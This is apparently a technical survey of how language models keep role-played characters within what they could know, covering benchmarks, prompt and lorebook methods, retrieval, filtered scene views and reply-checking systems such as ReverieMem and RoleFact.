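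The overall scores combine very different results for people and things. GPT-5.5 had a compliance gap of only 4.5% on modern concepts but 87.8% on people from outside the character's world, a group that here includes fictional people like Beth Harmon. The paper's appendices list 732 factual questions about such people. GPT-5.5 had said that the character did not know the person in 643 of these cases, but it answered all 643 questions anyway. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B also answered in every such case (446 and 390, respectively), while GPT-4o abstained in 17 of 588. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B abstained most often, but still in fewer than 40% of the cases where they had recognised the boundary.

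GPT-5.5's 45.2% is an average of very different results. It abstained on at least 85% of the questions about modern concepts but at most 12% of those about people. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. But the two kinds of question also differ in form. "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" has a true answer among the options, while a question about what Shakespeare does with a dead smartphone has no true answer.

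### Showing that the model held the fact

A model that picks Mr. Shaibel may only have guessed. To rule this out, Han and colleagues asked the same thing again with the model playing Beth Harmon herself: "Who taught you how to play chess?" They count a case as a "parametric override", in which stored knowledge wins out over the role, if the model meets three conditions:

- As Shakespeare, it says that he does not know Beth Harmon.
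- As Shakespeare, it nevertheless picks the true fact about her.
- As Beth Harmon, it picks the true fact again.

The override rate is the share of cases meeting the first two conditions that also meet the third:

Override rate = N(denies knowing, picks the fact, picks it again as the target) / N(denies knowing, picks the fact)

For GPT-5.5 this is 510/519, or 98.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 388/388, and the other models ranged from 50.5% (Qwen3-8B) to 87.2% (Llama-3.1-8B). Han and colleagues also asked the models the same questions without giving them a role. GPT-5.5 picked the true fact in 95.6% of the 519 cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 99.5% of its 388. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, so both models clearly had the facts in their weights.

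The formula leaves out every case in which the model answered and got the fact wrong, which matters a good deal for GPT-4o. It answered 571 questions about people it had denied knowing but picked the true fact in only 60. It picked the fact again as the target in 47 of those 60, an override rate of 78.3%. Those 47 cases are only 8% of all 571 answers, while the equivalent share is 79% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Suppressed knowledge therefore explains most of the two newer models' failures to abstain, but very few of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o may instead have been choosing the sort of answer that a person who didn't know would guess.

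Han and colleagues also acknowledge that their method shows only that a model has access to a fact, not where the fact came from.

### Differences between regions

Averaged over the six models, the compliance gap was 56.0% for Spanish characters, 48.6% for English-speaking ones, 45.7% for Chinese, 37.9% for Indonesian and 36.5% for Korean. The override rate was highest for the English-speaking characters, at 90.8%, and lowest for the Korean ones, at 68.9%. Han and colleagues think that models contain more information about characters from well-documented cultures, which makes that information harder to suppress. This fits evidence that facts which appear often in training data can be harder to override.

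But the order of the regions differs between models. GPT-4o's gap was 90.4% for Spain and 49.6% for Korea, whereas GPT-5.5's was smallest for the English-speaking characters, at 38.9%, and was 50.4% for the Korean ones. Qwen3-8B did worst on Korea. The mix of questions also varies by region, with questions about people making up 57% for Spain, China and Korea but only about half for the other two. With four characters answering in each region, one unusually famous outsider could also shift the result. Han and colleagues describe the regional patterns as broad tendencies.

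### How much the format contributes

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but they also show the model the true answer, so it only has to recognise it. A real passenger talking to Tamsin would not list five options. The model would have to produce "Mr. Shaibel" unprompted, and it could also give many replies that a fixed list leaves out, such as "Who's she?"

CHARM's wording also encourages models to answer. Its prompt includes instructions to "select the correct answer" and to choose what the character "would most likely provide". For Shakespeare and Beth Harmon, the first instruction favors Mr. Shaibel and the second favors abstention, and the prompt doesn't specify which takes priority. The abstention option, "I cannot answer that question", is also a poor fit for Shakespeare, and models might choose a better-worded one more often. Three models answered every question about people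 they had denied knowing, probably because they read the task as a quiz. TimeChara's prompt explicitly ruled out later facts and let characters reply freely, but GPT-4o still failed there more than half the time, so the format can't fully explain the failures.

The right answer to the awareness questions is always "No", so a model that denied knowing anybody would get a perfect score. CHARM would need questions about people the character does know, such as Shakespeare's fellow playwright Ben Jonson, to show that a model can tell them from people outside the character's world. It also pairs only 80 awareness questions about people with 732 factual ones, so each awareness answer counts about nine times in the four-way table.

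Some of the "historical" characters are also doubtful. They are supposed to date from before 1900, but they include Rocky Balboa, a boxer in films set from the 1970s onwards, and whether he knows what a smartphone is depends on the film.

The most important choice was to ask the two questions in separate conversations. This keeps the first answer from influencing the second, but it also means the model never contradicts itself within one conversation. When Han and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o whether the character knew the person and then asked the factual question in the same conversation, correct abstentions on the 732 questions about people rose from 10.4% to 80.6%.

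Han and colleagues warn that GPT-4o may only have been staying consistent with the "No" it had just given, and they regard the separate runs as a conservative measure of how well it can comply. If a silent first question about whether Tamsin knows Einstein makes her much less likely to explain relativity, it is useful to a game developer whatever the reason. Flag & Reason also helped models by asking them a separate question first. But Han and colleagues tested only one older model and asked no questions that the character should answer, so their figures don't show whether asking first would also make characters deny knowing their own neighbours.

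### Asking the dead about presidents

The boundary in CHARM is easy to find, since Shakespeare clearly lived long before smartphones. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests a boundary that depends on the exact date of a character's death. The researchers had models play 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993, including Marilyn Monroe and Marie Curie, and asked questions such as who the 41st US president was or who was president in a given year. The years ranged from 30 years before the character's death to 30 years after. The researchers expected the model to answer correctly about presidents up to the character's death and abstain on later ones, though they accept that some users would prefer a Monroe who knows about the present.

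They measured abstentions and answers separately because a reply can contain both. When asked about the 41st president, one simulated Marilyn Monroe explained that she had died in 1962 and then named George H. W. Bush. A simulated Marie Curie said she did not know who the 46th president was, so she asked her husband, who "told me it's Joe Biden". A checker that only looked for "I don't know" would pass both replies.

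All four models abstained far less often than Bai and colleagues expected on questions about the time after the character's death. Llama-3.1-8B abstained 18.7% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, and Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-nano less than 3%. Llama still answered 93.8% of these questions, and about 60% of its abstentions also included an answer. Claude's abstentions increased gradually over the years and Llama's increased more slowly, with no sharp change at the year of death.

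To find out why, Bai and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal activity to distinguish dead people from living ones. For Llama, the probes were almost 100% accurate when the prompt asked for information about a person, but only about 85% accurate when it told the model to play that person. Other probes classified whether a given year fell before or after the person's death. They were less accurate for years closer to the death, whether or not the model was playing a role. Llama seems to represent dates of death only roughly, which would explain why its abstentions did not start abruptly.

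Bai and colleagues also put the questions to Llama directly. Out of role, it always answered correctly when asked whether the person was dead or alive. In role, when asked "Are you dead or alive?", it gave the expected answer 88.9% of the time. It gave the correct year of death about 91% of the time out of role and 84% in role. The in-role figures are hard to interpret because answering "alive" as Marilyn Monroe is arguably good role-play. The prompt named the character but not the year, so the model had to answer either as the living Monroe or as one who somehow knows that she died in 1962. TimeChara avoids this ambiguity by placing the character at a particular date.

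### What role-play does to accuracy

Bai and colleagues also found an unexpected drop in accuracy when models played a character. Out of role, all four models answered every question about presidents correctly. In role, accuracy among replies in which the models did not abstain fell by about 8 percentage points in Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano, but barely fell in Claude. The decline also occurred when models played six living celebrities, including Taylor Swift, so confusion about death is not its only cause.

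Bai and colleagues attribute the loss to a shift in how the model represents time. They trained another kind of probe to estimate which year a question about a president referred to. When the models played a role, the probe's typical error grew from 2.6 to 10.8 years in Llama and from 2.2 to 5.4 years in Gemma. The order of events stayed almost intact, so the dates seem to have shifted without getting mixed up.

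This explanation works less well for their second set of questions, which asked whether works of art and entertainment came out in a given year. Llama's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 38.6% and Gemma's from 93.0% to 81.8%. But the probe's typical error on release dates grew by only 0.4 years for Llama and 0.7 for Gemma, too little to explain Llama's 46-point fall. Llama's score is also below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, so it must have been getting answers wrong systematically. The characters may have tended to say "no" to works that appeared after their deaths. That would be a poor way to respect the limits of a character's knowledge, and the scoring would count it as an error.

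A stricter prompt gave the character's year of death and told the model to compare it with the date of the event and abstain if the event came later. This raised the abstention rate for events after the character's death by 75.5 percentage points in Llama, 66.1 in Gemma, 88.4 in Claude and 87.4 in GPT-4.1-nano. Accuracy on the questions the models did answer fell again, by 6.5 to 13.7 points. Bai and colleagues think a model that commits more deeply to a role adjusts its sense of time to fit.

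Tamsin doesn't need to know any presidents, but she does need thousands of real-world facts that also hold in her world, such as how ropes and weather behave. Bai and colleagues' results raise the possibility that a prompt designed to keep Einstein out of her answers will also make her less reliable about these facts. Their questions all concerned dates, so the results can't show whether it would. Any such prompt is worth testing on questions the character should be able to answer, as well as on those she shouldn't.

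### Noticing a boundary and respecting it

Models tend to miss the limit of what a character could know when finding it takes precise information. An event later in the same school year, or two years after the character's death, looks much like something the character could know. Results from TimeChara and the death-year probes both show that models are least sure about such events. The remedy is to supply the missing information or work it out in a separate step. Doing so roughly doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on later events and made all four of Bai and colleagues' models abstain far more often.

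When the boundary of a character's world is obvious, models usually fail because they don't keep to it. GPT-5.5 hardly needs to be told that Shakespeare never met Beth Harmon. Zhang found the same problem in free conversation, where characters repeated speech that the models knew the characters could not hear. More information about the boundary will not help much in these cases, but making the model state the boundary just before answering might, as it did with GPT-4o. Even a direct reminder sometimes fails, as it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

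The evidence doesn't show which failure is more common in practice. CHARM's boundaries are nearly all obvious, so its models had little chance to miss them. Many of TimeChara's boundaries are subtle, but it didn't ask the characters themselves whether an event had happened yet. A fairer comparison would use easy and hard boundaries, let characters reply freely, and include questions they ought to answer. It would also need newer models, since most of the commercial ones in Zhang's October 2026 scenes rarely revealed a secret.

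All the characters in these three tests are famous, so the model's stored knowledge includes the limits of what each character could know as well as the facts beyond them. It includes when Monroe died and which book has the flying car. For Tamsin, the model has only her description, which mentions neither Einstein nor most of the people she has met. That makes little difference with Einstein, whom any model can place in our world. But if a passenger asks after "old Marlowe", he could be the Elizabethan playwright or a man who mends nets at the north landing, and his absence from the description doesn't show which. Tamsin's author can resolve this by listing the people she knows, or by deciding that she should ask, "Which Marlowe?"

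## Putting the setting into the prompt and controlling what the model sees

An author using a commercial model usually cannot change its weights, but can change everything in its context. The simplest method is to write the rules of the setting into the prompt. More elaborate methods choose which lore to include for each reply, or leave out anything the character could not know.

### Written rules and character sheets

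Most developers begin with a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 42 research papers on computer-controlled game characters. In 37 of them, the researchers described the character in the system prompt. In 29, they added written rules, for instance to restrict a character's vocabulary or enforce the lore, and in 29 they supplied the current state of the game world, such as which objects are nearby.

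A character sheet can be long, and a good one can keep a character's own facts consistent over a long story. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned 40 stories into simulations and gave each main character a card with its personality, manner of speech, relationships, private knowledge and limits of ability, along with its goals and a record of the turning points in its life. The researchers interviewed the characters about their cards at five points in each simulation, and all six models kept average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100. In the first interview, the researchers also checked that a character's answers contained no fact from another character's card.

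For Tamsin, the relevant part of a sheet might read:

> Iron floats on water, so nobody makes anchors from it, and ferries tie up to posts on the bank. There is no moon, so boatmen carry lanterns at night. Tamsin knows the river, its landings and her regular passengers. She has never heard of any person or place from our world.

This spells out the consequences that Tamsin would meet at work, so the model doesn't have to derive them. It is also a short, coherent passage, and in experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, models followed such passages more readily than a single false sentence.

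There is little direct evidence on how much such rules help. *Talk Less, Call Right* (Ruangtanusak, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, 2025) tested several prompts in a competition for game characters that ran on GPT-4o-mini. The best prompt combined a character card with strict rules and raised the overall score from 0.519 to 0.571. Most of the gain came from function calls, the commands with which a character looks up an item or accepts a quest, where the score rose from 0.442 to 0.531. The conversation score rose only from 0.597 to 0.611, and a prompt without the strict rules did slightly better, at 0.617. This is unsurprising, since the rules mostly concerned function calls, and an instruction like "Make at most one call per turn" is much easier to follow than "know only what Tamsin knows".

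Players may not notice the extra rules either. In *Symbolically Scaffolded Play*, Figueiredo and Elumeze (2025) built a detective game in which GPT-4o plays an interviewer and two murder suspects. Ten people played it with a loose prompt and with a tight one that included detailed rules and the full lore. The players reported no reliable difference between the two versions except when something visibly broke down. Figueiredo and Elumeze then redesigned the tight prompt, added retrieval, and had another language model judge the result. It rated the interviewer, who supplies the facts of the case, as more stable, but the suspects as less believable. Ten players are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and their general impressions don't measure whether the characters made fewer knowledge errors.

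Authors also can't foresee everything. Mian and colleagues cite a study whose developers found that short personality prompts "can't cover all scenarios", and that GPT filled the gaps with violence nobody had intended. Tamsin's sheet mentions anchors but not nails, horseshoes or the blacksmith's boat. A longer sheet would help, but every token in it makes each reply slower and more expensive.

### Lorebooks

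A lorebook is a collection of short entries about a setting that a program inserts into the context only when they seem relevant. SillyTavern, a program for chatting with AI characters, calls this feature World Info. According to SillyTavern's *World Info*, the documentation for the feature, it works like this:

1. The author writes an entry, which consists of some text and a list of keywords.
2. Before each reply, the program searches the most recent messages for the keywords. The author decides how many messages it searches, a setting called the scan depth.
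3. The program inserts the text of every entry that has a match, until it reaches a limit on the number of tokens.

The model receives only the inserted text, so each entry has to make sense without its title and keywords. By default, a one-word keyword must match a whole word. Without this setting, the keyword "king" would also match "liking" and load an irrelevant entry.

Suppose Tamsin's author writes an entry with the keyword "iron" and the text "Iron floats on water." A passenger says, "Drop anchor here, I want to fish." Nobody has said "iron" recently, so the program finds no match and inserts nothing. Tamsin says, "Right you are," and the anchor sinks to the bottom. The mistake resembles the missed consequences in earlier examples, where the model had the rule but didn't follow it through, except that this time the model never received the rule.

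The author can add "anchor" as a second keyword, which fixes this message. But if the passenger next says, "Can we stop here a minute?", the model may bring up the anchor itself. The program searches for keywords before the model writes, so a word in the reply cannot load an entry in time. The author would have to guess every remark that could lead the model to mention iron.

Entries can also trigger one another. In SillyTavern's example, an entry about a cow named Bessie mentions her friend Rufus, so a message about Bessie also loads the entry about Rufus. An entry for "ferry" that mentioned iron would load the rule about iron in the same way. But it is simpler to mark the rule as always on, which is possible in both SillyTavern and *Lorebook*, the equivalent feature in the story-writing service NovelAI. A changed law of nature can matter in any scene and usually takes only a sentence or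 two, so it should always be in the context. People and places suit keywords better because players tend to mention them by name.

Even names get used less as a conversation goes on. If a passenger asks about Marlowe and then says "he" for the next ten messages, Marlowe's entry drops out of the prompt once his name is further back than the scan depth. SillyTavern lets an author keep an entry active for a set number of messages after it loads, and NovelAI can search up to 10,000 characters of the story. Both take up space that other entries might need.

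SillyTavern can also restrict an entry to particular characters. An entry about the silver in the flour barrel could load for the two merchants but never for Tamsin, which is a simple way to enforce a knowledge boundary. The author has to set the restriction by hand and change it if a merchant tells her the secret. The documentation also warns that the model may not use an entry even when it is in the context.

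In the survey by Mian and colleagues, 18 of the 42 papers described some store of lore. The survey doesn't separate keyword lorebooks from other kinds. It also includes only research papers, so lorebooks may be more common in consumer programs than in the papers it covers.

### Retrieval by similarity

Instead of matching words, a program can match meanings. It uses an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program stores a vector d for each entry, computes a vector q for the latest messages, and inserts the entries with the highest similarity, which is commonly the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

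similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

With this method, "Drop anchor here" could load an entry about iron and water even though the two share no words. But it might instead load entries about fishing, the north landing or the price of a crossing. SillyTavern, which also offers this method, warns that nobody can predict exactly which entries it will insert, and recommends keywords for predictable results.

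Xoul AI, a character chat service, searches by keyword first and by similarity only if no keyword matches. In its example, a user asks about "that blonde woman I saw earlier", and the program finds the entry for a blonde character called Sarah Green. For Tamsin, this order can miss a relevant rule. If a passenger says, "Drop anchor, I can see Marlowe on the bank," the name loads Marlowe's entry, and the program skips the similarity search that might have found the rule about iron.

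Retrieval is less common than the simpler methods. Mian and colleagues found it in 6 of the 42 papers they reviewed, and that count includes agents that look up skills, such as how to make a tool in *Minecraft*, instead of lore.

Retrieval looks for relevant text, and the most relevant passage is often the one the character must not know. Retrieval from whole novels cut GPT-5-mini's rate of correct refusals from 38% to 10% in the tests by Tang and colleagues. The rate was similar with more sophisticated retrieval, at 8.7% for RAPTOR, which searches summaries as well as passages, and 11.3% for HippoRAG, which searches a network of linked facts. A third system, ComoRAG, refused correctly 45.9% of the time but answered only 33.0% of the questions that the character could answer. A program can also use retrieved passages to check a finished reply, as in the RoleFact method of Sadeq and colleagues,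 but this check doesn't stop the model from using them while it writes.

### Secrets that are in the prompt

Many games put secrets into the prompt on purpose, whereas a retrieval program might insert one by accident. These games keep one record of everything that happens in a scene, with notes on who can hear, see or understand each event, and send the whole record to the model. In the October 2026 study *Curse of Knowledge*, Zhang tested whether models follow those notes.

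In one scene, Qwen3.5-9B plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented coastal town. The model receives her description and a record in JSON, a text format for structured data. The record contains the line "The glove is in the church", spoken by Alex, and a field that marks it as inaudible to Mira. A companion then asks Mira what she learned about the item and its location. She replies, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church," and adds that Alex was not speaking to her. In a separate test, the same model correctly answered that Mira had not heard him.

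To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang compared each scene with its twin, which in this case puts a broom in the stairwell. Zhang calls the resulting measure net use:

net use = (% of replies that name their own scene's fact) − (% of replies that name the twin's fact)

A reply counts as naming a fact if it mentions either the object or the place. Pure guessing gives a net use of zero, and the measure reaches 100 percentage points only if every reply names its own scene's fact and none names the twin's. Zhang also ran control scenes in which the character could hear or understand the speech, and measured how often the replies used what was said. Without these controls, a model whose characters never revealed anything would look perfect.

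Zhang's first set of scenes used characters from an existing game and gave the averages for 11 open-weight models of 67 points for speech in an unknown language and 72 for unheard speech. A second set used invented characters such as Mira and added two more kinds of secret, actions the character could not see and private messages it could not read. Net use in the second set averaged 60.7 points, with 75 for unheard speech, 36 for speech in an unknown language, 61 for unseen actions and 72 for private messages.

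A character can use the secret even when the companion doesn't ask for it. In the first set, net use was 82 points when the companion asked what had been said and 50 points when the companion only asked what to do next. In another test, characters played by four models chose between two places to search, and they chose a place 49 to 63 points more often when the hidden fact pointed to it. In a stealth game, a guard with this fault would walk straight to the player's hiding place without saying anything suspicious, so a check of the dialogue alone would miss the fault.

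The five commercial models that rarely revealed a secret used permitted information in about 99% of the control replies, so they weren't just refusing to talk. When Zhang raised the reasoning effort of the sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, from low to high, its net use fell from 26 to 3 points in the condition where the record listed only the languages the character speaks. Longer reasoning helped the open-weight models less. It made almost no difference for foreign speech, and the 8.5-point reduction for unheard speech came almost entirely from one model, Qwen3.8-27B.

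### How the layout changes the result

Some of the good results depended on details that should not matter. For the same kind of question, Gemma-4-31B revealed unheard speech at 51 points in the first set of scenes but at 0 points in the second. To find out why, Zhang took the prompts from the second set and replaced one part at a time with its equivalent from the first. The record marked the speech as inaudible in every version.

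Changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma-4-31B's score from 0 to about 61 points, and to 96 points on a fresh set of scenes. The layout barely changed Qwen3.8-27B's score, but changing only the character sheet raised it from 9 to 68 points. When Zhang changed the system prompt, character sheet, layout and question together, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The other four commercial models stayed at or below 1 point.

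Stating the boundary explicitly in the prompt also helps. When the record only listed the languages a character speaks, every open-weight model had a net use above 45 points. A note that the character did not understand the speech lowered the average by 22 points, and a sentence saying that the character doesn't speak the language lowered it by 33.

So a developer can't assume that a result from one prompt will hold for the next. This is awkward for a game because every character has a different sheet. Qwen3.8-27B may keep the merchants' secret when it plays Tamsin but reveal it when it plays the harbour master. A routine update that rearranges the scene record could also make the model reveal information it withheld the day before.

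### Rules, lists and filtered scenes

Zhang first added a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand. This lowered net use by about 20 points, from 82 and 87 points for the two kinds of speech, but it also made characters use permitted information 9 points less often. The effect varies widely between models. A similar instruction halved the leak in Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, to 23 points each, but left Qwen3.5-9B at 85. Adding examples to the prompt lowered net use by 40 points in an exploratory test with four models, so including sample dialogue may help.

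In the list-first method, the model lists what its character can hear, see and understand at that moment, then replies using only that list. This cut net use by 65% on average and reduced the use of permitted speech by only 2 points. But its success depends on whether the list leaves out the secret. Four models, including Gemma-4-31B, wrote lists without the secret and then revealed almost nothing. GLM-4.7-Flash put the hidden object or place in 91% of its lists for foreign speech, so the extra step helped little. A developer who uses this method should have software check the list before the model sees it again, which is easy if the game has a record of the secret.

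Zhang also compared several methods on the same six open-weight models and 48 scenes. The first four columns of figures give net use in percentage points. The last column gives the share of control replies that used information the character was allowed to have, averaged over the four kinds of event.

| What the model received | Unheard speech | Unknown language | Hidden action | Private message | Permitted information used |
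|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | 57 | 31 | 46 | 57 | 89% |
| Whole scene and a written rule | 34 | 32 | 27 | 31 | 96% |
| Scene as filtered by the model | 48 | 2 | 22 | 5 | 73% |
| Scene without the hidden event | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87% |
| Character view | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87% |

Unlike in the earlier test, the written rule did not make characters more reticent in this comparison, but it had no effect on speech in an unknown language. Letting the model filter the scene worked well for foreign speech and private messages, but it also removed things the character knew. For example, Qwen3.8-27B reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character understood Japanese.

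The last two methods take the decision away from the model by using software to remove the hidden event before the scene reaches the model, based on the notes on who can perceive what. The character view also adds whatever the character would notice. A hidden action becomes "Alex appears to put something away", and a private message becomes the sight of someone sending a message. Across all 11 open-weight models, the character view lowered average net use from 60.7 points to zero without reducing the use of permitted information.

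Deleting the event also stopped the leaks, but characters in four models then mentioned the visible part of a hidden event in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% under the character view. For Tamsin, the game should therefore replace the merchants' conversation with something like "Two merchants are talking quietly at the stern." When the passenger asks about them, she can say that she saw them talking but couldn't hear a word.

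Other developers have built the same separation into their programs. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes a version of Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to find the werewolves among them. Only the game engine stores everyone's role, and it builds a separate context for each player before each decision. It gives the names of the other werewolves only to werewolves, and the result of the seer's nightly check only to the seer. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang and colleagues keep the full text of each story in a separate context, where one model answers factual questions from the model that runs the world.

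Zhang acknowledges that the character view is only as accurate as the notes behind it. If the game wrongly records Tamsin as out of earshot, she will deny hearing a conversation that took place beside her. The notes must also be updated as news spreads. Once a merchant confides in her about the silver, it belongs in her view, and once she tells the passenger, it belongs in the passenger's too. For games without such notes, Zhang recommends the list-first method with a check on the list.

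### Tagging the facts of a novel

Novels don't come with a record of who was within earshot, as a game can, so ReverieMem, which Tang and colleagues introduced in June 2026, builds one. A language model divides the novel into scenes, writes a first-person summary of each scene for every main character who was there, and extracts individual facts. It tags each fact with the characters who could know it. The researchers then checked the facts and tags against the text. They obtained 12,468 facts from eight novels, including *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*.

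A character can get access to a fact in four ways:

- Direct experience: in *A Study in Scarlet*, Stangerson knows that Drebber went to Euston Station because he went with him.
- Observation: Jefferson Hope knows it too, because he followed them there.
- Membership of an organisation: in *Around the World in Eighty Days*, people at the Reform Club can know that Phileas Fogg's photograph hangs there.
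- Common knowledge: everyone in Tom Sawyer's town knows that summer evenings are long.

When somebody asks character c a question, the system first finds relevant summaries of scenes that c lived through. The model then writes narrower questions about details that the summaries leave out, and the system searches for the answers only among the facts that c could know:

F_c = {f ∈ F : c ∈ V(f)}

Here F is the set of all facts from the novel. The system repeats the search until it has enough for an answer or reaches a limit. The model then replies in character, and the prompt instructs it to admit ignorance in the character's voice if the material doesn't support an answer. ReverieMem also selects samples of the character's speech in a similar mood, which affects style more than knowledge.

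Tang and colleagues tested the system on their own set of 4,386 multiple-choice questions. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them but not to the other 1,944. Two of the questions are for Dr Seward, who runs the asylum in *Dracula*. He can say where his escaped patient went because he found the man in the grounds of a deserted house. But he should decline to say whom Lucy was imitating, because she wrote about it only in her private diary.

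The overall score, called Knowledge Boundary Fidelity, is a weighted harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

KBF = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁/a₁ + n₂/a₂)

Here n₁ and a₁ are the number of questions the character can answer and the share it gets right, and n₂ and a₂ are the number it should refuse and the share it does refuse. For ReverieMem, this gives 4,386 / (2,442/0.681 + 1,944/0.812), or 73.3%. (The paper prints a₂ in both denominators, evidently by mistake, since its results match the formula given here.)

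A harmonic mean penalises a system that does well on one kind of question but poorly on the other. With an ordinary weighted average, simple retrieval would score 40%, slightly ahead of BookWorld, an earlier system for building characters from novels, at 39%. With the harmonic mean, simple retrieval scores 18.9% because it so rarely refuses to answer, and BookWorld scores highest of the six systems that ReverieMem was compared with. All the systems below ran on GPT-5-mini.

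| System | Answered correctly | Refused correctly | KBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| Simple retrieval | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| BookWorld | 41.6% | 35.5% | 38.7% |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3% |
| ReverieMem, ignoring the tags | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| ReverieMem, with random tags | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6% |

ReverieMem's lead over BookWorld is large, but the test favours it because the same tags that limit its search also define the right answers. The test counts refusal as correct when a fact's tag doesn't list the character, and ReverieMem excludes the fact from its search in exactly those cases. The other systems had no access to the tags. If a tag is wrong, ReverieMem can earn a point for an answer that matches the error. The researchers checked the tags and questions themselves and discarded borderline cases, but no independent annotators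 have relabelled them.

The last two rows of the table give a rough measure of how much the tags contribute. Without them, ReverieMem scored 52.6%, so about 21 points of its 35-point lead over BookWorld depend on the tags and 14 do not. Random tags lowered the score further, mainly because they hid facts that the character needed. A similar system for another novel would probably score lower if other people wrote the answer key, since readers can reasonably disagree about what Dr Seward might have learned from a friend.

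The extra steps also slow the replies, which took 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.0 seconds for a prompt with only the character's profile. Some players would accept the delay in a text adventure, but it is slow for a spoken conversation.

### Facts that no filter can remove

Even with the tags, ReverieMem failed to refuse 19% of the questions it should have refused. Some of these answers may have been guesses based on the scenes it retrieved. But *Dracula* and *Treasure Island* are famous books, and Tang and colleagues recognise that a model can supply a forbidden fact from memory when retrieval does not.

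Zhang's scenes are designed to exclude this possibility. The glove's location in the church appears only in the prompt, so the leak falls to zero when that detail is deleted. Einstein's theory, the fact that iron sinks, and the facts that models playing Shakespeare revealed in CHARM are all in the model's weights, so the model still has them even if a program keeps them out of the context.

Inventing new names, as Gu and colleagues did, helps with particular people and places but not with general knowledge about metals and water. Even an elaborate system has to rely on written rules there. ReverieMem's final prompt, for example, instructs the model to use nothing beyond the memories and facts it has received.

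Tamsin's game can keep the merchants' secret by leaving a few words out of the prompt. But leaving out the word "iron" would make matters worse, because the model would then have only its stored knowledge to rely on. The author has to include the setting's rule about iron and the consequences that matter on a ferry. Even then, the model may still write that the bar sank.

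## Checking each reply against the setting

A game can check each line the model writes before showing it to players. If the model drafts a line in which the iron bar sinks, a program can compare it with the rules of Tamsin's world and ask for a new version. Unlike filtering the input, this can catch mistakes that come from the model's weights as well as from the prompt. But recognising a mistake usually requires another call to a language model, which has also learned that iron sinks and may miss the error.

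### How RoleFact checks a draft

Sadeq and colleagues designed RoleFact in 2024 for characters from existing films and plays. It answers each question in six steps:

1. A search program finds the scenes in the script that are most relevant to the question.
2. The model drafts a reply in character, using those scenes and a description of the character.
3. The model splits the draft into single claims and puts each one in the third person, with names instead of pronouns.
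4. The model compares each claim with the scenes. If the scenes support it, it stays.
5. For each remaining claim, the model answers m times, without seeing the scenes, whether the story supports it. If it says yes k times, the claim stays when k/m ≥ t, where t is a threshold.
6. The model rewrites the draft without the claims that failed. If the question rested on a false assumption, the character may correct it.

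Suppose that m is 5 and t is 0.6, so a claim needs at least three votes. One test question asks Anakin Skywalker of *Star Wars* how his friendship with Spock influenced him during the Clone Wars. Imagine that the model drafts this reply: "Spock was a true friend. Obi-Wan trained me well, and growing up on Tatooine made me tough. I even lost a hand to General Grievous." With made-up votes, the check might go like this:

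| Claim | Do the scenes support it? | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spock was Anakin's friend | No | 0 of 5 | Removed |
| Obi-Wan trained Anakin | Yes | Not needed | Kept |
| Anakin grew up on Tatooine | No | 3 of 5 | Kept |
| Anakin lost a hand to General Grievous | No | 2 of 5 | Removed |

The final reply could be, "I know no Spock. Obi-Wan trained me well, and growing up on Tatooine made me tough." The check was right about the hand, which Anakin lost to Count Dooku.

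Asking five times smooths out occasional wrong answers. If the model says yes to a claim with probability p each time, and the votes are independent, the claim survives with probability

P(k ≥ 3) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This is 94% when p is 0.8 and 16% when p is 0.3. But if the model reliably gives the wrong answer about a false claim, p is close to 1 and more votes won't help.

### Results in 2024

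Sadeq and colleagues tested RoleFact on their Script Grounded Character Role-play (SGR) dataset, which has 72,000 interview questions for more than 2,000 characters from 1,152 stories. A quarter of the questions are adversarial, like the one about Spock. Another quarter are open-ended, such as asking Hagrid for his fondest memory of Harry, Ron and Hermione. In the rest, the character has to continue a dialogue or comment on a particular scene, and should not know what happens later.

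Factual precision is the share of claims in the replies that the story supports. The researchers also counted the supported claims in each reply, as a measure of how informative it was. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Type of question | Precision, ordinary role-play | Precision, RoleFact | Supported claims per reply, ordinary | Supported claims per reply, RoleFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.61 | 0.72 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
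| Open-ended | 0.76 | 0.88 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Continuing a dialogue | 0.65 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| About a scene | 0.74 | 0.85 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

In answers to questions about a scene, claims that drew on later events fell from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies, a drop of 44%. In continued dialogues they fell by 33%, but 38.5 per 100 replies remained. The drop was only 13% to 15% for Vicuna-7B, the weakest of the three models. Developers have since replaced all three, so these 2024 figures may not hold for current models.

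RoleFact may miss later events partly because the voting prompt in step 5 names the story but not the point the character has reached in it. A claim about Harry Potter's last year at school can therefore pass when he is supposed to be in his first. TimeChara's remedy avoids this by working out the time and place of an event separately.

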